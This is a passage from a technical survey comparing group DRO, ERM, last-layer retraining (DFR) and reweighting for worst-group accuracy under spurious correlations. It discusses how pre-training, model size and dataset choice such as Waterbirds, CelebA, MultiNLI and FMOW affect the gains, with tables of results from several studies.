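| DFR on reused training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| DFR on training data, rare groups kept out of the ERM stage | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

When DFR retrains the last layer on data already used to train the network, it falls behind group DRO's published results on all four datasets, by 1 point on Waterbirds and by 6 to 12 on the others. The likely reason is that the network fits its rare training examples so closely that their features no longer resemble those of new examples from the same group, so the last layer is trained on a different distribution from the one it is tested on. Keeping the rare groups out of the ERM stage avoids this, and it recovered most or all of the lost accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments. So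 the network can learn good features of blond hair without training on blond men, but the last layer needs examples the network wasn't trained on.

Some of DFR's success on Waterbirds comes simply from having balanced data for a network pre-trained on ImageNet. When Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of this ResNet-50 on only the balanced validation images, worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA.

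### Whether group DRO learns better features

DFR can also be used to compare the features that networks learn. If two networks get equally good last layers, any remaining difference in accuracy must come from their features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* to study what group DRO changes. They trained networks with ERM and with group DRO, measured worst-group accuracy, then refitted both last layers on balanced held-out data and measured it again.

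Besides the usual benchmarks, the evaluation included FMOW, a set of satellite images showing 62 kinds of building or land use, grouped by world region. The CivilComments results use four broad groups, which makes the accuracies higher than those over 16 groups.

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Group DRO | Gain | ERM, refitted | Group DRO, refitted | Gain, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.8% | 90.6% | 21.8 | 91.1% | 90.0% | −1.1 |
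| CelebA | 44.0% | 90.6% | 46.6 | 89.4% | 91.1% | 1.7 |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 33.1% | 1.7 | 41.6% | 42.5% | 0.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 73.5% | 6.0 | 72.6% | 73.3% | 0.7 |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 80.4% | 19.4 | 78.8% | 77.3% | −1.5 |

After refitting, ERM and group DRO were within two points of each other on every dataset. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on FMOW, where the test images are more recent than the training images and the held-out data helps the network adapt. The last layer trained with group DRO was apparently already nearly optimal. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that ERM's features are about as good as group DRO's, and that group DRO's advantage comes mainly from weighting the features better.

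Izmailov and colleagues tuned group DRO's settings for the highest worst-group validation accuracy but used default settings for ERM, which makes group DRO's gains before refitting look larger than they should. The uneven tuning strengthens their conclusion about features, since group DRO was no better than ERM after refitting even though only group DRO had been tuned.

The same experiments help explain why group DRO depends so heavily on early stopping and strong regularisation. Without early stopping, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 68.5%, no better than ERM's, but retraining the last layer raised it to 88.2%. On CelebA, retraining raised it from 66.3% to 90.4%. Long training had mostly harmed the last layer's weighting of the features and left the features themselves usable. Weight decay showed a similar pattern. ERM on CelebA did worst without weight decay, about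 5 points below the best setting, but after last-layer retraining, the network trained without it did best.

The finding has limits. Refitting the last layer measures how well a linear rule can predict the correct label from a network's features, so two networks may score equally and still represent images differently. MultiNLI is the least settled case, because the best published group DRO results there, near 78%, are above anything BERT-base reached with a refitted layer. The most important limit for judging the effect of pre-training is that all of the networks in this comparison were pre-trained. If ERM and group DRO both start from good features, training with either may not improve them much. A network with random weights has to learn its features from the biased data, so group DRO might still affect them.

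### What pre-training contributes

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated DFR on Waterbirds and CelebA with a ResNet-50 that started from random weights. They also tried a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, fitting the new last layer without fine-tuning the network first.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the task | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
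| Pre-trained and fine-tuned | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Pre-trained only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, pre-training supplies nearly all of the useful features. Retraining the last layer of a network trained from scratch gave a worst-group accuracy of 53.9%, little better than guessing, and an average accuracy of only 62.6%. Retraining stopped the network from relying on the background, which left it with few features of the bird to use instead. JTT had a similar worst-group accuracy, 49.9%, in the from-scratch runs of Kulkarni and colleagues.

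The results on CelebA were the opposite. Its own training data gave better features (85.0%) than ImageNet did (73.1%), and using both improved on training from scratch by only 3.3 points. Pre-training also did little for ERM. The pre-trained network still misclassified more than half of the blond men in the test set because its last layer weighted good features badly.

These results also compare random and pre-trained starts, but with DFR instead of JTT. With pre-training, DFR's gain over ERM shrank from 47.0 to 18.0 points on Waterbirds, consistent with Kulkarni and colleagues' claim. On CelebA it barely changed, from 45.2 to 41.4 points. Pre-training shrinks the gain where it greatly improves ERM, which it did not do on CelebA.

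Kirichenko and colleagues explain the contrast by dataset size. Waterbirds has too few training images for a network to learn good features from scratch, while CelebA has about 34 times as many. Size must be part of the explanation, but it is not enough on its own. Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT from random weights on MultiNLI, which is larger than CelebA, and got a worst-group accuracy of 26.0% with ERM and 45.4% after refitting. With pre-training, the figures were 66.1% and 73.8%. On FMOW, which has about 77,000 training images, a network trained from random weights was not competitive either.

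The difficulty of learning the core feature therefore also matters. Hair colour is a simple visual property, whereas judging whether one sentence follows from another requires broad knowledge of language. Digits are also easy to learn, and Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network without pre-training to recognise digits whose colour matched their class 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 40.8% with ERM and 91.6% with DFR, close to the 94.5% that ERM reached when colour and class were unrelated.

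### Waterbirds and its overlap with ImageNet

The network that reached 88.7% had not been trained on Waterbirds before its last layer was refitted. Izmailov and colleagues measured 88.2% in the same way. Both figures exceed the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues got by fine-tuning a pre-trained ResNet-50 with well-tuned ERM, and slightly exceed their 87.1% for group DRO. Fine-tuning on Waterbirds before refitting the layer added only about 4 or 5 points.

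ImageNet is unusually good preparation for this task. The standard version, with 1,000 classes, includes dozens of kinds of bird, and a larger version, ImageNet-22k, has many of the Waterbirds species as classes. Izmailov and colleagues took ConvNeXt Large, a newer image network pre-trained on the larger version, and reached 94.0% on the worst group by fitting only a last layer. Fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds first raised this only to 94.3%.

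They advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features, especially with large-scale pre-training. The same caution applies to the claim about shrinking gains, because Kulkarni and colleagues saw their largest contrast on Waterbirds. Few other tasks match their pre-training data so closely, so results on Waterbirds probably overstate the effect of pre-training elsewhere. On MultiNLI, a BERT that had not been fine-tuned reached only 37.4% with a new last layer, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Fine-tuning raised that to 73.8%.

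### Small training sets and random weights

If last-layer retraining is sufficient because of pre-training, it should struggle when a network starts from random weights and has little data. Delzer and Bender tested this situation in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026), although their purpose was to compare methods for correcting biased models under conditions like those in medicine. In their tests, Group DRO generally did better than DFR.

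They used five image tasks, each with two classes and one spurious feature:

- Squares: whether a small square is dark or bright, with the brightness of the background as the spurious feature.
- Smiling: whether a CelebA face is smiling, with the opacity of an added watermark.
- Blond: whether a CelebA face has blond hair, with gender.
- Camelyon17: whether a tissue sample contains breast cancer, with the colour cast of the hospital that made the image.
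- Follicles: whether an ovarian follicle is at an early or a growing stage, with its size.

Every dataset except Follicles came in two versions with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, each class had its own rare group, with 8 training and 2 validation images, while in the asymmetric version only one class did. Follicles had 1,205 training images, with 93 in the smallest group.

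Delzer and Bender first trained a ResNet-18 from random weights with ERM on each dataset. They then applied every method to that same biased network, so group DRO continued from an ERM solution. Group DRO updated all layers on the whole training set, while DFR updated only the last layer on a balanced subset of 32 training images, or 372 on Follicles. They chose the final models by the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies on the validation data.

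| | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: DFR | Worst group: group DRO | Group average: ERM | Group average: DFR | Group average: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 68.1% | 73.9% | 77.1% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% |
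| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% |

Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than DFR on seven of the nine datasets, and its mean over all nine was 48.4%, against 35.8% for DFR and 22.3% for ERM. Its lead over DFR in group-average accuracy was smaller. It was ahead on five of the nine datasets, with a mean of 71.3% against 68.8%. A method that adds generated images of the rare groups did better overall than either, with the highest group average on six datasets.

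Improving the worst group could reduce accuracy on the large groups. On symmetric Squares, ERM classified the two majority groups almost perfectly and got nearly everything else wrong. Group DRO classified about half of the rare images correctly, but its worst-group accuracy was 50.3% and its average over the four groups was 61.3%, so the majority groups can have averaged no more than about 72%. Overall accuracy would also be at most about 72% on data with the training proportions, where the majority groups make up 98% of the images. On asymmetric Squares, the majority groups stayed accurate, though the network became less confident about them.

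Delzer and Bender attribute group DRO's lead over DFR mainly to the fact that it updates all of the network's parameters. Group DRO could therefore change the features, while DFR kept the ones ERM had learned. This fits the idea that a network without pre-training may need better features as well as better weights. Delzer and Bender also point out that group DRO used the entire training set.

The comparison put DFR at a disadvantage in other ways. Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method would have the same data, but they acknowledge that this probably weakened DFR, as it had in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments. They also fine-tuned the existing last layer, whereas the original method discards it and fits a new one. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the layer barely changed. A new layer would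 have started without the old one's bias. On Follicles, the network had classified only 81.6% of the 372 images correctly beforehand, so DFR had errors to learn from, and it did better than group DRO. But with about 150 test images, a four-point gap in the worst group could be due to one or two images.

Model selection was also close to random on the other eight datasets, which had only two validation images per rare group. Delzer and Bender repeated some of the runs with group labels from an automated tool. On symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the images that the tool assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy nevertheless rose from 4.8% with the true labels to 40.8% with the faulty ones, which is hard to explain except by chance. The tool produced no usable labels on four of the nine datasets, which is a practical obstacle for both methods.

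The Blond results also suggest that dataset size matters. With the full CelebA training set and random initial weights, Kirichenko and colleagues reached 85.0% on blond men by refitting the last layer. With 800 images, DFR reached 35.8% and 41.8% on the rare group, and group DRO, which can change every layer, reached 39.4% and 43.0%. The networks and the amount of balanced data also differed, but eight examples of a rare group seem too few for either method without pre-trained features.

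## Seven pre-trained image models fine-tuned with and without group DRO

Group DRO's gain also depends on the choice of pre-trained model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), a different team from the Liu and colleagues who developed JTT, fine-tuned seven image models with both ERM and group DRO in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training*. On Waterbirds, pre-training on about eleven times as many images cut the gain from 10.7 to 4.1 points for one architecture and from 6.9 to 3.7 for another. ERM made fewer errors after the larger pre-training, which is the main reason for the first drop but explains only about a quarter of the second.

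### The models and the baseline

Each model is either a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer (ViT) of the size that Kulkarni and colleagues used. Four were pre-trained to classify labelled photographs. One of each architecture was trained on ImageNet-1k, the standard version with 1.3 million images, and one of each on ImageNet-21k, which has 14.2 million images in 21,841 classes. The other three were pre-trained on the ImageNet-1k images without labels. Two of these, a ResNet-50 and a ViT, come from MoCo, a method that trains a network to match differently altered copies of the same picture. The third is a ViT from MAE, which hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.

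Liu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of each model, with five runs per method, and used the official validation data to select models. They measured worst-group accuracy on two of their five datasets, Waterbirds and the FMOW satellite images. On the other three, they tested the models on hospitals, wildlife cameras or image styles absent from the training data.

The ERM baseline on Waterbirds is unusual because every training batch contains the same number of images from each of the four groups, which amounts to reweighting. The Waterbirds gains therefore show what group DRO's changing group weights and adjustment for group size add to balanced sampling.

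Even so, the baseline was weak. With the standard ResNet-50 it reached 80.7% on the worst group, whereas reweighting reached 88.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' study and 87.6% in Idrissi and colleagues'. Group DRO's 87.6% would not improve on either of those results.

Tuning also favoured group DRO. The search grid had 40 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for ERM, but up to 200 settings for group DRO, which could pair each combination with five strengths of the size adjustment. A full search over all the methods on Waterbirds requires training 960 models, and the searches for all five datasets trained only about 3,000. The seven pre-trained models therefore can't each have had a full search, and some may have used settings better suited to another model.

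### Smaller gains with more pre-training data on Waterbirds

The table gives worst-group accuracies, with standard deviations over the five runs. The second-to-last column shows how many of ERM's worst-group errors group DRO eliminated.

| | Pre-training | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Gain | Share of errors removed | Average accuracy, ERM / group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
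| ViT | ImageNet-1k, labels | 76.3% ± 2.4 | 87.0% ± 1.1 | 10.7 | 45% | 94.7% / 88.8% |
| ViT | ImageNet-21k, labels | 88.5% ± 0.6 | 92.6% ± 0.5 | 4.1 | 36% | 96.2% / 93.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k, labels | 80.7% ± 1.1 | 87.6% ± 0.4 | 6.9 | 36% | 93.6% / 88.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21k, labels | 82.9% ± 1.4 | 86.6% ± 1.1 | 3.7 | 22% | 96.0% / 93.5% |
| ViT | ImageNet-1k, MoCo | 84.7% ± 1.3 | 86.7% ± 0.8 | 2.0 | 13% | 90.1% / 90.1% |
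| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k, MoCo | 82.5% ± 0.8 | 88.1% ± 0.8 | 5.6 | 32% | 92.7% / 90.6% |
| ViT | ImageNet-1k, MAE | 81.7% ± 2.0 | 87.4% ± 1.0 | 5.7 | 31% | 92.8% / 88.6% |

The mean gain over the seven models is 5.5 points. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k reduced the gain by 6.6 points for the ViT and by 3.2 for the ResNet-50, and both drops are more than three times their standard errors.

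To test whether ERM's higher starting point alone explains the drop, suppose group DRO always removes the same share $s$ of ERM's worst-group errors. If ERM's worst-group accuracy is $a$ per cent, then

$$\text{gain} = s\,(100 - a)$$

For the ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, $s$ is 10.7/23.7, or 45%. If group DRO had removed the same share of errors with ImageNet-21k pre-training, where ERM had an error rate of 11.5%, the gain would have been 5.2 points. The actual gain was 4.1 points, 6.6 less than with ImageNet-1k. ERM's lower error rate accounts for 5.5 points of that difference, and the smaller share of errors that group DRO removed accounts for the other 1.1.

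The same calculation works poorly for the ResNet-50. It predicts that the gain would fall from 6.9 to 6.1 points, but it fell to 3.7. With the larger pre-training set, ERM improved by 2.2 points, while group DRO got 1.0 point worse, which may be chance. The pre-training procedure may also have affected the comparison, because the ImageNet-21k version of this network came from a separate project that used its own procedure. The overlap between ImageNet-21k and the Waterbirds species may also have helped both architectures.

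The kind of pre-training mattered as much as the amount of data. Three of the ViTs were pre-trained on the same ImageNet-1k images, yet the gain from group DRO was 2.0 points after MoCo, 5.7 after MAE and 10.7 after training with labels. Group DRO brought all three to about 87%, so the gains differed almost entirely because accuracy under ERM differed. Group DRO reached between 86.6% and 88.1% with every model except the ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that when pre-training data is limited, the simpler visual features learned without labels are more useful against a spurious correlation.

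Larger pre-training sets also reduced group DRO's loss in average accuracy, from 5.9 to 3.0 points for the ViT and from 5.1 to 2.5 for the ResNet-50. The ratio of worst-group gain to average-accuracy loss therefore changed much less than the worst-group gain itself.

The best ERM result on Waterbirds in the study's summary table, a worst-group accuracy of 92.6%, comes from GroupMix, a training method that Liu, Xu and colleagues count as a form of ERM. GroupMix blends pairs of training images and gives examples from small groups more weight in the loss, so it needs the same group labels as group DRO. Plain ERM never exceeded 88.5%. The best of GroupMix's four versions matched group DRO's best result on the worst group and had higher average accuracy, 94.1% against 93.2%, with weights that depend only on group size and stay fixed during training.

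### Larger models

Pre-trained models also differ in size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of image networks and BERT models, starting from either pre-trained or random weights. They trained every model with ordinary ERM until it fitted the training data almost perfectly, and kept hyperparameters fixed within each series.

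On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, larger pre-trained models did better on the worst group. A pre-trained ResNet with 152 layers had about 18% lower worst-group error on Waterbirds than one with 18 layers. Networks trained from scratch gained nothing from being larger. This is probably because a large network can learn more from ImageNet than a small one, but 4,795 bird pictures are too few for the extra capacity to help. On CelebA, size made little difference with or without pre-training, which agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that pre-training improved ERM only a little there.

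These results differ from the earlier finding that larger networks do worse on small groups. But that finding concerned reweighted training, whereas Pham and colleagues left the data unbalanced. LaBonte and colleagues later found that size helped pre-trained ResNets more on Waterbirds when the classes were balanced.

If ERM improves with model size only after pre-training, then group DRO's gain could shrink as pre-trained models grow but stay the same for models trained from scratch. Pham and colleagues did not test this because they trained no models with group DRO. They report worst-group accuracies of 84.6% for group DRO against 39.5% for their own ERM models on Waterbirds, 88.3% against 58.4% on CelebA and 77.7% against 67.5% on MultiNLI, but they took the group DRO figures from Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 study of pre-trained models. The comparison therefore mixes two training set-ups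 and does not show how group DRO performs when models are trained from scratch.

### Group DRO on CLIP features

Results for CLIP, a family of models that learned from images and their captions, help show whether a smaller gain from group DRO means the method itself is working less well. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, report worst-group accuracies for a CLIP ResNet-50 and the much stronger CLIP ViT-L/14. Both pre-trained networks stay frozen and only a linear classifier on their features is trained, so the results concern how each method weights features, as in last-layer retraining. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they include MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the spurious feature is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

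| | CLIP model | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 75.1% | 67.2 | 73% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 65.9% | 90.8% | 24.9 | 73% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 11.9% | 84.1% | 72.2 | 82% |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 28.3% | 88.3% | 60.0 | 84% |
| MetaShift | ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 83.2% | 7.8 | 32% |
| MetaShift | ViT-L/14 | 84.6% | 93.9% | 9.3 | 60% |

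On Waterbirds, group DRO's gain was 42.3 points smaller with the stronger model, but it removed 73% of ERM's errors with both models, so ERM's higher starting point explains the whole difference. The share of errors removed also hardly changed on CelebA. On MetaShift, group DRO removed almost twice the share of errors with the stronger model, so its gain grew slightly even though ERM had improved by 9.2 points.

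Group DRO also lowered average accuracy less with the stronger model, by 1.2 points instead of 9.7 on Waterbirds and by 3.5 instead of 5.2 on CelebA. On MetaShift, it raised average accuracy by 0.7 points instead of lowering it by 7.1.

The very large gains with the ResNet-50 depend on a poor baseline. Training a linear classifier on the frozen network with ERM gave a worst-group accuracy of 7.9% on Waterbirds. When Zhu and colleagues kept the network frozen but used ERM to train either the text prompts or a small added network instead, accuracy rose to between 61% and 62%, only about 13 points below group DRO's 75.1%. DFR came within two points of group DRO on Waterbirds with both CLIP models.

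Some newer models leave little to gain on Waterbirds. In *$A^2$* (2026), the largest model from *DINOv2*, a family of vision transformers trained without labels, reaches a worst-group accuracy of 94.9% on images cropped to the centre. Training needs no group labels, and another method could add at most 5.1 points. The crop helps because the birds tend to be near the centre. With the same crop, the small DINOv2 model reaches only 78.7%.

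However, the group DRO result in *$A^2$* is the previously reported 91.4% for a ResNet-50, so the study can't show what group DRO would add to DINOv2. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also takes all its group DRO figures from earlier papers.

### Satellite images

On FMOW, Liu, Xu and colleagues found almost no gain from group DRO, even though ERM still made many errors. The five regional groups differ greatly in size, with 1,582 training images for Africa and 34,816 for Europe. The ERM baseline balanced the groups on Waterbirds but not on FMOW.

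| | Pre-training | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ImageNet-1k, labels | 34.5% | 35.8% | 1.3 |
| ViT | ImageNet-21k, labels | 37.9% | 39.0% | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k, labels | 34.9% | 36.1% | 1.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21k, labels | 37.2% | 37.1% | −0.1 |
| ViT | ImageNet-1k, MoCo | 36.2% | 35.2% | −1.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k, MoCo | 36.4% | 37.2% | 0.8 |
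| ViT | ImageNet-1k, MAE | 39.1% | 37.9% | −1.2 |

Group DRO raised worst-region accuracy by an average of 0.3 points across the seven models, and each model's change was less than twice its standard error. ERM misclassified more than 60% of the worst region's images with every model, so high accuracy under ERM cannot explain the small gain. Group DRO removed only about 0.5% of these errors, compared with 32% on Waterbirds. It also had almost no effect on average accuracy.

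A plausible explanation is that FMOW has no single misleading cue like the background in Waterbirds. Buildings and land look different from one region to another, and giving Africa more weight does not add new African images. Choosing a better pre-trained model helped more. ERM's accuracy ranged from 34.5% to 39.1% across the models, and MAE did best, although it was pre-trained on the smaller ImageNet without labels.

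A more recent model gave a larger gain on the same dataset. In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large ViT from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The model has 306 million parameters and learned from a much larger one that had been trained on about 1.7 billion images. They fine-tuned all layers and used the same network, classifier and training schedule for ERM and group DRO.

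Worst-group accuracy on FMOW was 40.5% with ERM and 46.4% with group DRO, a gain of 5.9 points. The older MAE model had a similar ERM accuracy, 39.1%, but group DRO did slightly worse than ERM on it. The gain from group DRO therefore does not depend only on ERM accuracy.

The 5.9-point gain calls for some caution. Gardès and colleagues tried three step sizes for the group weights and report the best, but even the worst gave 43.7%, 3.2 points more than ERM. They report no spread between runs for either method, and the older models' standard deviations on FMOW ranged from 0.5 to 2.9 points. The best result also depended on dividing the training images into 16 groups by year, as grouping them by region gave at most 44.6%.

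Much of this gain may come from avoiding damage that ordinary fine-tuning does. When Gardès and colleagues froze the DINOv3 network and trained only a small classifier on its features, worst-group accuracy was 45.0%. Fine-tuning with ERM lowered it by 4.5 points, and group DRO raised it by only 1.4 points. Training the classifier first and then fine-tuning everything with ERM gave 44.1% without group labels in training, which is 2.3 points below group DRO.

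Gardès and colleagues also trained the same kind of network from scratch with ERM. Its worst-group accuracy was 24.3%, so pre-training raised ERM's result by 16.2 points. They did not train a network from scratch with group DRO, so its gain over ERM without pre-training is unknown.

### Many groups and unfamiliar test data

Group DRO can seriously hurt performance when there are many small groups and the test data comes from none of them. iWildCam contains wildlife camera pictures, grouped by camera location. Its usual measure is macro F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms for each species and then averages over species, so it does not measure worst-group accuracy.

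On new cameras, Liu, Xu and colleagues' seven models scored an average of 35.4 with ERM and 18.0 with group DRO, and every model did worse with group DRO. The DINOv3 model scored 43.4 with ERM and 26.1 with group DRO. Better pre-training raised both scores, but group DRO still scored 17.3 points lower than ERM, close to the average gap of 17.4.

Gardès and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the 243 training locations, many of which have very few pictures. Loss estimates for those locations are unreliable, and the group weights can shift sharply towards a few locations. The score fell from 26.1 to 9.3 as the step size for the weights rose from 0.01 to 1.

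Group DRO made little difference to the DINOv3 model on datasets with fewer groups. On microscope images of proteins in human cells, with 35 cell lines as groups, ERM and group DRO both had a macro F1 of 52.6. On chest X-rays, with five camera positions as groups, group DRO scored 80.0 and ERM 80.7 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it. Neither score shows performance on the worst group, so group DRO may have helped some groups and hurt others without changing the overall score.

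## Language inference: a gain that remained after pre-training

On MultiNLI, group DRO kept most of its advantage over ERM despite pre-training and careful tuning. Sagawa et al. and Idrissi et al. each fine-tuned a pre-trained BERT and measured worst-group gains of more than 10 points. In a 2023 benchmark by Yang et al., the gain was 9.2 points, according to figures reprinted in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. The three studies' results differ much more on the effect of sampling every group equally.

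| Worst group, MultiNLI | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO | Gain, equal sampling | Gain, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | −1.6 | 11.3 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 67.6% | 69.6% | 78.0% | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | 66.8% | 72.3% | 76.0% | 5.5 | 9.2 |

In Yang and colleagues' figures, resampling also lowered average accuracy from 80.9% to 77.2%, while group DRO left it at 81.1%. (The reprint lists resampling as a remedy for unequal classes, but MultiNLI's classes are already equal, so it presumably balanced the groups.)

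### What a negation word gives away

In the first sentence of one MultiNLI pair, a narrator examines some coffee cups, remembering that Mrs Cavendish had brought Cynthia her coffee. In the second, the narrator examines the cups but "forgot it was Cynthia who prepared the coffee". The correct label is contradiction, but the second sentence has none of the four words that define the negation groups ("no", "never", "nobody" and "nothing"), so a model has to compare "remembering" with "forgot". Idrissi and colleagues' group DRO model classified the pair correctly, while their reweighted and subsampled models labelled it neutral. They picked this pair by hand, so it illustrates the task but isn't evidence about the methods.

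Negation words are a strong clue, but they appear in only 14,671 of the 206,175 training pairs (7.1%). A classifier that answered "contradiction" whenever it found one and "entailment" otherwise would be right 38.1% of the time, compared with 33.4% for always answering "entailment". Second sentences also contain many other clues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) trained a small language model on only the second sentences of SNLI, the predecessor of MultiNLI. The model reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

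Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that group DRO does so much better than balancing here because negation is rare. A network can't rely on negation alone, so it has to learn other features anyway, and removing the clue completely brings little benefit. Balancing removes it completely but discards much of the training data, whereas group DRO shifts the weights only as far as the losses require.

The group sizes support only part of this. The table below uses the four broad groups for CivilComments. Its last column comes from the tuned results of Idrissi and colleagues.

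| | Less common attribute | Smallest group's weight under equal weighting, relative to ERM | Data left after subsampling | Group DRO's lead over reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water background, 26% | 21 times | 4.7% | −0.5 |
| CelebA | Men, 42% | 29 times | 3.4% | 2.6 |
| MultiNLI | Negation, 7% | 23 times | 4.4% | 8.4 |
| CivilComments | Identity mentioned, 40% | 5 times | 19% | −2.1 |

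The spurious attribute is indeed much rarer in MultiNLI than in the other datasets. But balancing is no more drastic there than on Waterbirds or CelebA, where it works well. Unequal weights also make a model's estimates noisier, and a standard formula expresses the loss as an effective sample size. If $m$ groups have equal total weight and group $g$ has $n_g$ examples, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m^2}{\sum_g 1/n_g}$$

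On MultiNLI this gives about 27,800, or 13% of the training pairs, compared with 14% for Waterbirds and 12% for CelebA. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, argue that the usual weights are suboptimal because they ignore this added noise. Their models generalised better when they optimised the weights together with a retrained last layer.

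The same proportional loss of data may still hurt more on MultiNLI, because language inference is harder to learn than hair colour. MultiNLI also has less imbalance to correct, because its classes are already equal. Reweighting by class alone adds only 0.4 points there, whereas on CelebA and CivilComments it provides more than half of the gain from reweighting by group.

### Why weights that follow the loss do better

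Equal weighting uses group size as a guide to difficulty, but size is a poor guide on MultiNLI. The smallest group, entailments with negation, has 1,521 training pairs. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of misleading clues in text classifiers, the hardest group is neutral pairs with negation, which has 1,992. Equal weighting counts each entailment with negation about 1.3 times as much as each neutral pair with negation.

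Group DRO corrects such a mismatch during training by shifting weight to the neutral pairs while their loss is higher. Reweighting keeps drawing the smallest group at the same rate even after the network has fitted it. Idrissi and colleagues' best reweighted model trained for two epochs. If each epoch drew as many pairs as the training set contains, the model had by then seen every entailment with negation about 45 times, but only 64% of the entailments without negation. Their best group DRO model trained for 5.4 epochs. These results fit Sagawa and colleagues' explanation that reweighting overemphasises the rare group.

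### Learning from a few counterexamples

Pre-trained language models resist some spurious patterns under ordinary ERM. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) traced this resistance to the few training examples that break the pattern. They studied word overlap rather than negation. In MultiNLI, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs, includes cases where it doesn't. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply that the manager saw the tourists.

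A similar test used paraphrases. Models were trained on pairs of questions from Quora, where questions with the same words usually mean the same thing, and then tested on pairs from PAWS, where the questions share words but differ in meaning. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained on ten times as much text.

| Trained with ERM | MultiNLI, average | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
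| BERT-base, from scratch | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base, pre-trained | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large, pre-trained | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base, pre-trained | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large, pre-trained | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

On HANS, the model trained from scratch did no better than guessing, and accuracy rose with model size and the amount of pre-training text. On PAWS, pre-training hardly helped.

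To find out where the HANS improvement came from, Tu and colleagues ranked the non-entailment pairs in MultiNLI by word overlap and removed the highest-ranked ones before fine-tuning. Only 727 of the 393,000 training pairs are non-entailment pairs with complete overlap. Once they had removed 6.4%, most pre-trained models scored close to chance on HANS, about as badly as models trained from scratch. Removing the same number of random pairs did not change accuracy. But removing counterexamples also makes word overlap a more reliable clue in the remaining data, so the models lost useful examples and training rewarded reliance on overlap more strongly.

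Removing fewer examples had a clear effect on the paraphrase task. A BERT model that had also trained on related datasets scored 45.9% on PAWS. Removing 228 counterexamples from the Quora data lowered this to 38.2%, while removing 228 random examples lowered it only to 44.3%.

The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on the pattern. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on HANS, all of them soon reached 100% accuracy. With the same number of PAWS examples, about 12,000, they struggled to reach 90%. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex, which may explain why pre-training helped so little on PAWS.

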